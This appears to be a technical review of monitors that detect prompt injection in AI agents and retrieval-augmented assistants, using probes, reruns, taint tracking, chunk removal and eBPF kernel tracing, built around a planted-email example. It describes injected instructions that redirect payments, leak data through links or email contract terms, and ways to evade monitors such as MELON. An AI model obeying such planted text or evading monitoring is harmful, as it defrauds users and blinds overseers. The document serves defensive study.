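These cases show that reassuring reasoning is poor evidence that the agent is safe, and that detecting exposure to an injection does not show whether the agent obeyed it. The monitor still has to check the answer or the tool call. It is unclear how often larger models behave this way. The same kind of probe worked about as well on the largest models in the study, but those models obeyed far fewer injections (0.4% for GLM-5.2 and 1.5% for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3, against 24.1% for Qwen3-8B).

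### What a probe can learn instead of the injection

An AUROC of 0.97 on the usual test does not establish that an exposure probe has found something in the model that corresponds to an injection, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They used Dong and colleagues' procedure on six open models and examined the harmless examples, which came from the same attacked runs, either before the injection arrived or after the agent had moved on. The attacked moments therefore occurred at different stages of the conversation from the harmless ones, and at the attacked moments the agent had usually just read more text.

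To measure how much this helps, they built a classifier that uses no information from the model. It takes seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation (the step, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output). The other three are the length of the prompt, the length of the latest tool output, and the combined length of all tool outputs. This classifier scored an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. With only the four position numbers, it scored 0.80 to 0.86.

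Dong and colleagues tested on new applications and new attacks, which is normally a good safeguard but can't expose a shortcut present in both the training and the test data. Every application in AgentDojo places its injections in a similar way. Dong and colleagues also got an AUROC of 0.965 on a mixture of two other agent benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring, although those benchmarks could contain shortcuts too.

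Kale and Vishwanath then built comparisons that remove the shortcuts. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains an injected block of text that is addressed to the agent, appears to be signed by the user, and orders the agent to send money elsewhere. A *clean twin* is the same point in the same task without the block. A *harmless look-alike* keeps the block, greeting and signature but replaces the order with a notice that a planning meeting has moved to Friday. They also tried the attacker's order as plain text, without the block, and harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

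The standard probe could still partly distinguish an attack from its clean twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. But at the default threshold of *p* = 0.5, it flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. Companies that use probes as a first check on tool outputs would have to run a slower second check on each of these.

To address this, Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, which they call matched negatives. They also added plain-text attacks, so that the formatted block alone would no longer indicate an attack. The next table compares regularised logistic regression classifiers trained with and without these additions. It gives the median share of cases flagged at *p* = 0.5 across the six models.

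| Case | Familiar applications, standard data | Familiar applications, matched negatives | New applications, standard data | New applications, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply and the classifier still caught nearly all the plain-text attacks. Both additions were necessary because twins mainly corrected the classifier's dependence on position, while look-alikes mainly corrected its dependence on formatting. Adding the same number of harmless moments from other stages of the conversation helped much less than adding twins.

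In new applications, the classifier raised few false alarms, but its scores were low in general and it missed 42% of the plain-text attacks. Results also varied greatly between models. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins, the improved probe caught 96% of formatted attacks on Qwen3-8B and 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. For at least four of the six models, the agent had ignored most of the missed attacks anyway.

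The improved training data helped the probe much less in catching attacks that had fooled the agent. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of these attacks in familiar applications. The same classifier trained without matched negatives caught 91%, and the standard probe caught 79%.

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output and uses no activations. With matched negatives, it flagged only 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications and caught all the successful attacks at the same kind of threshold. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account within each application, so the classifier may have partly memorised account numbers. In new applications, with the threshold carried over from training, it caught only 38% of successful attacks,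 compared with 82% for the probe. When the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, the classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. A company that can't read activations may therefore not be much worse off, provided it can collect normal traffic from its own system.

### When Attention Tracker meets long tool outputs

Attention Tracker did poorly when Kawasaki and Lee tested it in AgentDojo's banking and Slack applications, although Gupta and Tembey's comparison makes it look like the best choice for detecting successful attacks. Its average AUROC was 0.57, barely above chance, while the same implementation averaged 0.97 on short, single prompts. The models were five small ones from earlier generations, such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, and the AgentDojo sample had only 51 items, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is large.

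Tool outputs in AgentDojo are long and structured, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked cases largely overlapped. Selecting the heads on AgentDojo data instead of synthetic sentences raised the average only to 0.62. The researchers found one reason on Qwen2-1.5B, where attention to the user's instruction rose during an attack in about 42% of the heads. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it selects only those in which attention falls.

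Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, uses every head and gives each a weight

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{(1-\varepsilon)(s^2_{\text{harmless}} + s^2_{\text{attack}}) + \varepsilon}$$

where *ε* is a small constant that keeps the weights stable. The weight is large when the two groups differ clearly and consistently, and its sign shows which way attention moves. Adding up each head's focus score times its weight gives the suspicion score. When trained on AgentDojo, AttnDA averaged 0.94 there. When trained on any of three other datasets, it managed only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo, so most of the improvement depended on having examples from the same environment.

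The gap between 0.57 and 0.949 overstates the conflict between the two studies. Gupta and Tembey's 0.949 covers only successful attacks. Over all attacks, Attention Tracker scored 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. Kawasaki and Lee did not separate successful attacks from failed ones, and they used older models and longer external texts. It is not yet clear which of these differences matters most, and on a prompt with five long chunks from a document store, Attention Tracker could perform as it did in either study.

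### Access, and the step from agents to retrieved documents

For most companies, reading activations means running an open model on their own or rented machines. Hidden states are fairly easy to save. Attention weights are harder to save because the common fast attention code never stores the full table. Kawasaki and Lee used slower code that does, and measured a rise in peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for a classifier on hidden states. Attention Tracker needs only the last row of the table, so better software could reduce the memory needed. Some newer models also have fewer attention heads to examine. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has full attention in only one layer in four.

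A company that rents a closed model can run a small open model alongside it and read the open model's internal state instead. Dong and colleagues fed Qwen3-8B transcripts from other agents, and a probe on Qwen3-8B detected exposure to injections about as well as probes on the agents' own models. Wen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to screen texts for GPT-3.5, now long out of date, and cut the attack success rate on their benchmark from 33.57% to 0.12%. InstructDetector doesn't need the user's question, so it can check each chunk once, when the chunk enters the store. This makes it as much an input filter as a monitor. A second model can detect an injection, but it is less likely to show whether the main model is about to follow it, because that depends on the main model's own computation.

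Results from agent benchmarks carry over only partly to RAG question answering. Kawasaki and Lee say they do not know whether their findings extend to RAG. Three differences seem likely to matter. First, in a simple RAG system, each question produces one prompt with a similar number of chunks of similar size, so a probe that had relied on position and length would lose much of its apparent accuracy. Second, the attacker in AgentDojo usually wants an action unrelated to the user's request, such as a payment to a stranger, while the attacker in Variant A wants a different answer to the employee's own question, which may change the model's representation of its task much less. Third, a search for payment terms tends to retrieve chunks about payment, many of which contain genuine instructions to a human reader. Even with matched negatives, Kale and Vishwanath's probe flagged a third of such instructions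 in familiar applications.

Tan and colleagues used a RAG system for RevPRAG, but they were trying to detect poisoned answers. Wen and colleagues' test was close to RAG because it used documents, but they inserted unrelated instructions into articles and did not include a search step.

A company can reduce the uncertainty by building its test from its own system. For the Halden question, it would record the model's activations with the planted email among the five chunks, then with the same email minus the instruction (the clean twin). It would repeat this with an email in the same format announcing a change of office hours, and with one asking staff to quote the invoice number on every payment. After recording activations for a few hundred questions, it could train a probe on some of them and test it on questions and suppliers absent from the training data. It should also record whether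 the model gave the false account number each time, and check how well prompt length alone would have detected the planted instructions. Dong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.909 with only 256 training examples, so the amount of data is manageable, although that score comes from the kind of test that Kale and Vishwanath showed to be too easy. The company's test also would not cover an attacker who knows about the probe and searches for wording that makes the hidden states look harmless.

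## Following retrieved text into answers and tool calls

A company that uses a closed model cannot read its activations, but it controls the application around the model, so it can record the retrieved chunks, the answer and every proposed tool call. It can also rerun the model on an altered prompt. Several monitors use this access to test whether a piece of retrieved text caused a particular tool call or answer.

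### Repeating the task without the user's request

In Variant C, the employee asks about payment terms and the assistant tries to email the contract terms to an outsider. Without the employee's question in the prompt, the assistant would probably still try to send that email, because the planted chunk still contains the instruction. It would probably not look up Halden's contract, since only the question gave it a reason to. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a monitor for agents on this difference. Each time the agent proposes its next action, the monitor does the following:

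1. It holds back the proposed tool calls.
2. It builds a masked prompt, in which a neutral request replaces the user's. The neutral request is, roughly, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. The masked prompt contains all the tool results so far but none of the agent's earlier actions.
3. It runs the same model on the masked prompt and adds any resulting tool calls to a list, which it keeps for the whole run.
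4. It compares each proposed call with each call on the list and stops the agent if any two are too similar.

For the comparison, the monitor writes each call as a short text and converts it to a vector. If *C* is the set of proposed calls, *H* the list and *φ* the embedding model, the monitor raises an alarm when

$$\max_{c \in C,\ h \in H} \cos\big(\phi(c), \phi(h)\big) > 0.8$$

For emails the text includes only the recipient, and for payments only the recipient and the amount, because other details can vary between two runs of the same attack. The monitor keeps a list because the masked run has no user task to finish, so it may carry out the injected task several steps before the real run.

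The masked prompt encourages the model to follow instructions, so an injection can trigger a tool call in the masked run even when the real agent ignores it. MELON raises an alarm only if both runs make the call, so it detects successful attacks but not injections that the agent ignores.

AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with injected tasks to make 629 attack cases. Undefended GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 16.06% of these cases, averaged over four injection styles, and MELON reduced this to 0.24%. Zhu and colleagues gave no true-positive rate, but the drop implies that MELON stopped more than 98% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The most effective style was a message that appears to come from the user, and MELON reduced its success rate from 51.03% to 0.95%.

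MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, although the two runs can happen in parallel. It also stopped nine of the 97 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.28%, and the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine alarms identified real risks, because the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source without checking them. But in one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill gave the account number for the transfer. Accounts staff do this routinely and would soon want to switch off a monitor that blocked it.

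The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed on three models. In 48 of them, the attack worked through the text of the answer, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. MELON missed these because it compares only tool calls, and it would miss Variants A and B for the same reason. Comparing the text as well doesn't solve this, because two runs seldom produce the same wording. When Zhu and colleagues tried it, the success rate of the most effective attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%. An attacker who knows about MELON could also write the instruction so that it applies only if someone has asked about Halden. The masked prompt contains no such question, so the masked run would probably not make the call.

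### Checking where each tool call came from

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's run as a program and, while the agent works, builds a dependency graph showing which parts of the run affect which others. The nodes include the system prompt, the user's request, each tool result, and the name and parameters of each tool call. To connect them, a second language model reads everything that came before a proposed call and infers what led the agent to choose that tool and where each parameter came from. A registry supplies facts missing from the trace, such as which files a tool reads or creates.

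Each node then gets a level (low, medium or high) for confidentiality and another for integrity, which here means how far the system can trust the content. A node with no registered level inherits one from the nodes that feed into it. If several do, it takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. Before a tool runs, the monitor checks two main rules:

- Data may not flow to a destination with a lower confidentiality level.
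- Data may not flow to a destination that requires higher integrity.

In Variant C, the email to the outsider would break both rules. It would send high-confidentiality contract terms to a low-confidentiality mailbox. The recipient's address also comes from an untrusted email, while the recipient field of an email tool should require trusted data. But if the second model wrongly attributes the address to the employee's request, the integrity check passes.

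On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentArmor detected 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded, with a false-positive rate of 2.6%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 85% and 8%. The harmless cases apparently included attacked runs in which the agent ignored the injection, so the false-positive rate is not directly comparable with MELON's. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 72%.

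AgentArmor did much worse on the plainest attacks, which only add an instruction to a document. With GPT-4o, it detected 40% of these, although only 4% succeeded even without a defence. Wang and colleagues explain that the user in these cases had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so AgentArmor treats the whole file as trusted by default. A stricter setting catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate tasks. Requests to follow a document's instructions also caused MELON's false alarms, and neither monitor has a good way to distinguish the instructions the user meant from injected ones.

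A run with AgentArmor took about 21 seconds. Building the graph took about 70% of that time and used 13,609 tokens. Wang and colleagues did not count the extra model calls, but their method needs at least one for every proposed tool call. The model that builds the graph also reads the untrusted text, so an attacker could try to mislead it too.

That model also reads the reasoning the agent writes before it acts, which may reveal why the agent chose a call that looks ordinary by itself. Researchers dispute how reliable this evidence is, because a model can leave out what influenced it, and the agent in Dong and colleagues' experiment often failed to mention a risk. Some cloud providers also hide the reasoning, so a company that rents a model may not be able to read it.

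*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted text away from the model that checks tool calls. The checker receives the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned history of earlier calls, with only a short summary or status for each result. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether the parameters match what the user specified or the history established. If a call fails a check, the checker returns the reason and the agent can revise the call once. The revised call runs without a second check, but the risk is reduced because, by the paper's definition, the agent makes the revision from the cleaned history, without the raw retrieved text.

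AgentVisor cut the success rate of AgentDojo's most effective attack from 45.14% to 0.69%, with GPT-4o as the agent and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker. The agent still completed the user's task in 63.75% of these attacked runs, compared with 35.42% under MELON, which ends the run when it raises an alarm. AgentVisor needs one extra model call per proposed tool call, and another for each revision. Tasks took 1.41 times as long without an attack and 1.71 times as long under attack. AgentVisor is weakest when a parameter legitimately comes from a document, because a checker that cannot read the invoice or the planted email has little basis for deciding which account number is Halden's.

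### Tracking influence through paraphrase

Security engineers use taint tracking to follow untrusted data through a program. They mark the data as tainted where it enters and copy the mark to every value computed from it. This fails for language models, because a model may rewrite the tainted text completely or obey it without repeating any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a taint tracker for agents that looks for evidence that untrusted text influenced the agent, instead of following values through memory.

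The operator first lists the sources, which are tools that may return an attacker's text, and the sinks, which are tools that could do harm, such as sending an email. NeuroTaint records the path from one to the other. It also stores the taint marks with anything the agent saves to its memory, so it can connect a document from one session with an email sent days later. For each call to a sink, it tries the following tests in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

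1. **Canary.** The application adds a random identifier to the source text where it can. If the identifier appears in the tool call, the source text reached the call.
2. **Shared wording.** The tracker measures the longest sequence that the source and the call have in common, as a share of the shorter text. The usual threshold is 15%.
3. **Shared meaning.** It compares embeddings of the two texts, which can reveal a paraphrase. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from a document store or memory.
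4. **Shared meaning by passage.** It splits a long source into passages and compares each with the call, since a short injection has little effect on the embedding of a long page.
5. **Removal.** A language model sees the history with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder, and judges whether the agent would still have made the call.

Suppose the planted Halden email asks the assistant to forward contract terms to an archive address, and the assistant's outgoing message describes this as following company policy. The wording has changed, but the meaning may be close enough for the embedding tests to detect the match. If a planted email instead leads the assistant to choose a different tool, and the call contains none of the email's content, only the removal test can detect the influence. That test is less direct than MELON's second run because the language model predicts what the agent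 would have done without the email.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text influences a sink. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 (93.5%) and raised false alarms in 16 of the other 200 (8%). It caught all 60 cases in which exact identifiers or wording survived, 75 of the 85 that depended on meaning and 37 of the 40 that required the removal test. Ten of its 13 misses therefore involved text that the agent had rewritten, sometimes repeatedly or after storing it in memory. The same team designed the tracker and the benchmark, so results on another company's records could be worse.

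The checks added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. Each removal query used an average of 457 tokens, and NeuroTaint needs one query per untrusted source, so five suspicious chunks could require five extra model calls. NeuroTaint works on completed records, so it can identify why the email in Variant C was sent but cannot stop it from being sent.

NeuroTaint also detects influence without judging whether it is harmful. In a RAG system, retrieved text is supposed to influence the output, so a company would need a second step to separate harmful influence from normal use. Cai and colleagues tested such a step by having language models review the 203 flagged cases. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 genuine cases.

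### Removing one chunk at a time

A system that only answers questions makes no tool calls to compare, but the company can test how each chunk affects the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, used this method against knowledge poisoning. The model first answers with all *k* chunks in the prompt, then answers again *k* times with a different chunk missing each time. For chunk *i*, the suspicion score is

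$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + 0.5\,\max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original answer and the answer without the chunk. *ΔH<sub>i</sub>* is the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when the chunk is missing, which the researchers estimate from the probabilities of the output tokens. A chunk scores highly if its removal changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain. In the main experiments, the system discarded the highest-scoring chunk.

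For the Halden question, this takes six model calls. If the model follows the planted instruction whenever it is present, the results would look roughly like this:

| Chunks in the prompt | Variant A: account in the answer | Variant B: link in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Attacker's | Outside address containing the discount |
| Without the contract clause | Attacker's, but the 30 days may be missing | Same link |
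| Without the old invoice | Attacker's | Same link |
| Without the discount email | Attacker's | Outside address without the discount |
| Without the registration form | Attacker's | Same link |
| Without the planted email | Halden's, from the invoice, or none | No link |

A person reading the table can see which chunk is responsible, but the formula might pick the wrong one in Variant A, because two answers that differ only in an account number have very similar embeddings. Suppose removing the planted email gives *s* = 0.95 and *ΔH* = 0.2, because the model no longer has to choose between two account numbers. The email's score is then 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. If the answer no longer mentions the 30 days when the contract clause is removed, *s* might be 0.70 with no fall in uncertainty, which gives the clause a score of 0.30. The system would then discard the genuine contract clause and keep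 the planted email. For an accounts department, it would be better to extract account numbers, amounts and links from each answer and compare those directly.

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, the chunk-removal step reduced the attack success rate to zero in every completed configuration on a set of general-knowledge questions, with poisoned texts making up 5% to 30% of the data. But the attacks were weak, with success rates of only zero to 1.1% against an ordinary keyword search with no defence on the same data. Kumar and colleagues also left injected instructions out of their threat model, so the results are little evidence of how the method would handle Variants A and B. The method also wouldn't help much if an attacker planted two chunks with the same false number, because removing either one would leave the other in place.

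The company can run the six calls at the same time if it has the capacity, but it still has to pay for all of them. It could run the test only on answers that contain an account number. If one answer in twenty contains one, the average falls from six calls per question to 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25.

### Checking links and images

Detecting Variant B takes no extra model calls, because the attack depends on an address that software can examine. The application can convert the model's output with the same code the chat window uses, list every link and image address in the result, and compare each with a list of approved sites. It should do this before the chat window displays anything or fetches an image. To avoid the gaps that EchoLeak exploited, the application should not rely on searching the raw text for familiar link patterns, and the approved list should exclude any site that forwards requests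 elsewhere.

The application could also search each address for confidential values such as Halden's discount, but an attacker can tell the model to encode them. A stricter rule would allow only addresses that appear, character for character, in an approved list or a retrieved chunk. In Variant B, the model has to add the discount to the attacker's address, so the result matches nothing in the chunks, however the model encodes the figure. The rule would still allow an ordinary phishing link copied from the planted email. An attacker could also supply a separate address for each plausible discount and have the model choose one, which reveals the figure without changing any address.

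If the link check raises an alarm, the removal test can find the chunk responsible. If one answer in a hundred raises an alarm, the two checks need an average of 1.05 model calls per question, compared with six if the company ran the removal test every time.

### Why influence is not proof of an attack

Suppose nobody planted anything, and an employee asks for Halden's account number. The model takes it from the old invoice. If the application removes the invoice, the number disappears from the answer, so the invoice has as much influence as the planted email had in Variant A. Kumar and colleagues recognise that correct and poisoned passages can both be important to an answer. They argue that the answer becomes more stable and the model more certain only when the poisoned passage is removed. But the first part of their score rises with any change in the answer, including the loss of a correct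 fact. A rule that always discards the highest-scoring chunk would probably discard the invoice.

Agents have the same problem. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes parts of the prompt in turn to measure how much each one supports a proposed tool call. If untrusted text supports the call more than the user's request does, it treats that as a warning sign. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to this kind of score when the untrusted text is legitimate. They rebuilt the score from CausalArmor's published description because they had no access to its code.

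The researchers wrote 24 pairs of cases in which the user authorises the same action, such as a transfer to Alice. In one case the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other a banking tool does. In all 24 pairs, the score indicated an attack more strongly when the number came from the tool. This happened with both models used to calculate the score. Unauthorised versions, in which the money goes to someone else, scored as more suspicious still, so the score does contain useful information. But on average, moving the account number from the user to the tool changed the score more than changing the recipient did. A threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions.

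*AttriGuard* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of influence. It allows retrieved text to supply facts and parameters, but looks for tool calls that depend on the text's power to direct the agent. It weakens that power and checks whether the agent still proposes the call. If so, the call goes ahead, and otherwise it gets a further review. In Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, 57.5% of the unauthorised actions passed without that review, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of the unauthorised actions and 47.1% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The review blocked a larger share of the unauthorised actions it received, but too few of them reached it.

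The hardest case for Halden is a genuine notice of a new bank account. It would replace the invoice's number in the answer just as the planted email does, and a removal test would give the same result for both. An investigator can still use the test to find which chunk to examine. Whether that chunk is a legitimate basis for changing Halden's account depends on who sent it and how it entered the store, which the application has to record separately.

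## Monitoring the operating system and the network

An application trace may record a script as a single tool call, even if the script changes files or opens network connections. *AgentTracer* (2026), which traces injections through an agent's run, does not follow an attack into such a script. It recommends recovering the script's actions from operating-system records and linking them to the tool call that launched it.

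### System calls, process trees and eBPF

An ordinary program has to make a request to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Each request is a system call, and Linux has more than 300 kinds. A monitor that records system calls therefore covers programs whose developers never added logging.

A process is a running program. On Linux, a process usually starts another program by making a copy of itself (a fork), which then loads the new program (an exec). The kernel numbers each process and records its parent, so the processes form a tree. If an assistant starts a script and the script starts a mail program, a monitor can trace the mail program back to the assistant.

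eBPF is a part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. Before eBPF, according to the *eBPF Documentation*, anyone who wanted a new kind of kernel monitoring had to get the kernel's source code changed, which could take years to reach users, or load a kernel module, which could corrupt the kernel. An eBPF program first has to pass a verifier, which rejects it if it might run forever or access memory outside its bounds. The verifier checks that the program is safe to run, not what the program is for. By default, only privileged processes can load one.

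An eBPF program can attach to system calls and many other points in the kernel. It can also attach to a function inside an application through a *user probe*, which lets a monitor read text before the application encrypts it.

### How AgentSight links model output to system events

AgentSight, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues built, combines the text an agent exchanges with its model and the system events that follow:

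1. **Read the model traffic.** User probes attach to the functions that send and receive data in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. They copy each prompt before encryption and each reply after decryption.
2. **Record kernel events.** Other eBPF programs record when a process starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection. A filter in the kernel follows the process tree and keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
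3. **Link the two.** AgentSight connects a reply to later events by process ancestry, by timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and by matching arguments, such as a filename or web address that appears in the reply and then in a system call.
4. **Ask a second model.** AgentSight turns the linked events into a log and prompts another language model to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written analysis and a confidence score.

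Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a software project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server, as if this were a necessary build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

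This is one case study with no measured false-positive rate. The case was also fairly easy, because building software doesn't normally involve sending the account file to a stranger, whereas accounts staff do sometimes email contract terms to outsiders. As with AgentArmor, the attacker's text could mislead the second model.

AgentSight slowed agents only slightly, by an average of 2.9% across three tasks. It added 0.4% to the time an agent took to compile a project, 3.4% to the time to explore one and 4.9% to the time to write code. Each figure comes from three runs with AgentSight and three without. The smallest difference, a third of a second in a 92-second task, could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues did not report the overhead of the second model. The second model works separately from the agent, so its assessment can arrive after the data has left.

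### Following influence through files

Suppose an assistant writes a file, and ten minutes later a scheduled program reads and acts on it. The program is not a descendant of the assistant's process, and the delay is far outside AgentSight's time window. AgentSight might still connect the two by matching arguments, but only if some text from the model's reply reappears.

Agent-Warden, which Cui and colleagues published in September 2026, covers this case by putting marks on processes and files. The assistant's process starts with a mark, and the mark spreads as follows:

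- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A file gets a mark when a marked process writes to it, and keeps the mark if someone renames it.
- A process gets a mark when it reads a marked file.
- A parent process gets a mark when a marked child ends.

If an event carries influence from *u* to *v*, and *m* is 1 for anything marked and 0 otherwise, the update is

$$m_v \leftarrow m_v \lor m_u$$

where ∨ means "or". An event can add a mark but never remove one, so marks can spread a long way. A nightly backup program that reads one marked file would get a mark itself and pass it on to every file it then writes. The last rule also marks a parent that never used its child's output. Cui and colleagues accept such false links so as not to lose short-lived processes.

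To test the rules, the researchers had an agent's script write and rename a temporary file, which an unrelated program then read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two processor types and two versions of the monitor. An application-level tracing tool missed everything the unrelated program did. Because the researchers had designed the chain in advance, the result shows that Agent-Warden applies its rules reliably but doesn't measure its detection rate. In a separate stress test of rapid process and file operations, Agent-Warden increased the running time by 0.2% to 3.5% and the system's processor time by 0.6% to 3.7%.

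Agent-Warden doesn't record network connections, so in Variant C it could show that a process descended from the assistant had read the contract file, but not that any data had been sent out. It also misses some faster ways of reading and writing files, and it can lose a file's mark when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

Agent-Warden depends on a trustworthy kernel, eBPF system and loading program, so the company should run the assistant under an ordinary account without permission to turn off the monitor. If the company can't trust the kernel, it needs a monitor outside the host.

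### False alarms from generic detectors

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, measured false alarms, which the AgentSight study left out, though they tested different detectors and a narrower type of attack. They ran existing detectors on 60 harmless runs and 55 attacks that change the agent's own memory, instructions or configuration, which the agent is normally allowed to update.

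| Detector | What triggers an alarm | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | A file that differs before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | An event that matches a rule written in advance | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | A sequence of six system calls absent from normal runs | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Features of file writes, learned from examples | 15 of the 23 it could assess | 3 of 60 |

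STIDE flagged every attack but also nearly every harmless run, so it was useless as an alarm. AIDE flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent had updated its own files. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could assess fewer than half of the attacks. The 60 harmless runs were three repetitions of 20 tasks, so the false-positive rates are fairly uncertain.

Provenance, the record of which process changed which file, did not solve this problem. In each of 21 attacks and 21 matched harmless runs, the researchers could name the file and trace the change to the agent. This would help an investigator, but a detector could not use it to distinguish the attacks from the harmless runs.

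Chen and colleagues chose attacks for which the malicious and legitimate operations can look identical, so their figures do not predict how well a monitor would detect Variant C. They contrast these with operations that a policy can forbid outright, such as contacting a prohibited address, against which operating-system controls work well. Variant C can fall into either group, depending on how the email is sent.

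### Variant C, event by event

Suppose the Halden assistant runs on the company's own server, and its email tool starts a small mail program that attaches the contract. The table compares an email the employee requested with the one in Variant C.

| Event | Email the employee wanted | Variant C |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the document store | Company's store | Same |
| Model traffic, read through user probes | Request to email a named person, then a matching tool call | Question about payment terms, then a tool call with an outside address |
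| New process | The assistant starts the mail program | Same |
| File opened | The contract | Same |
| Network connection | Company's mail server | Same |

The kernel events are the same in both columns. A kernel record of a connection also contains little detail. For example, the monitor in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which looks for malicious machine-learning models, stores the address type, IP address and port number. These would identify the mail server but not the recipient.

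To distinguish the two emails, the monitor has to compare the assistant's actions with the employee's request. It should raise an alarm if the assistant sends an email the employee did not ask for, or sends one to an address the employee did not name or approve. For the Halden question, starting the mail program is enough to break this rule, because the employee only asked about payment terms. If the employee did ask for an email, the monitor also needs the recipient's address, which it can get from the tool call or the decrypted traffic.

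The monitor must also match each event to the request that caused it. A server may answer several employees at once from the same process, so process ancestry doesn't show whose question led to the email. The malicious-model monitor tags kernel events with an identifier set by the application, and the Halden assistant could use its run identifier in the same way.

The company could apply this rule to ordinary tool calls within the application, without kernel monitoring. Kernel events become useful when something other than the email tool sends the email. If the assistant runs a script that connects to a mail server, the trace contains no email tool call to match the connection. That mismatch is a good reason for an alarm, even without the recipient's address.

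### When the events happen on another machine

Many email tools send an encrypted request to an online email service instead of starting a local mail program. The service then sends the message from its own servers. A user probe could read the recipient in the request before encryption, but it couldn't observe the later steps.

If the AI provider runs the tool, the company's server may record only its usual connection to the model. In ShadowLeak, for example, the request that carried the stolen data came from the provider's machines. If the company rents the whole assistant as a service, it has no server on which to install eBPF programs and depends on the logs the provider supplies.

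Variant B has a similar gap. The assistant's server sends the answer to the employee's browser, and the browser later fetches the link or image. The server's kernel records only an ordinary reply. To observe the browser's request, the company has to monitor the employee's computer or the network it uses, where the request is one of many that the browser makes.

### A list of permitted destinations

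A general-purpose computer contacts so many addresses that an unfamiliar one is weak evidence of an attack. An assistant that answers questions about suppliers may need only the document store, the model service and the mail server. If the company blocks all other connections, an alarm about a blocked connection is much more informative because it shows that an explicit rule was broken.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, uses a separate list of permitted destinations for each role. Its research and development agents, for instance, can reach only three services. The network blocks and logs every other connection, so an injected instruction can't make an agent contact an arbitrary mail server. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents with a longer list of 205 permitted domain entries. Its firewall rejected any traffic from the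 agent's user account, including traffic from child processes, that didn't go through the proxy (the program that checks each destination). Without this rule, a script could avoid the check by connecting directly.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a sudden rise in denied calls as a strong signal of an injection attempt in progress. That seems plausible for an assistant with a short, stable allowlist. But software updates and libraries that report usage to their developers can also cause denials, so the company still has to check which process tried to connect and what the assistant had just read.

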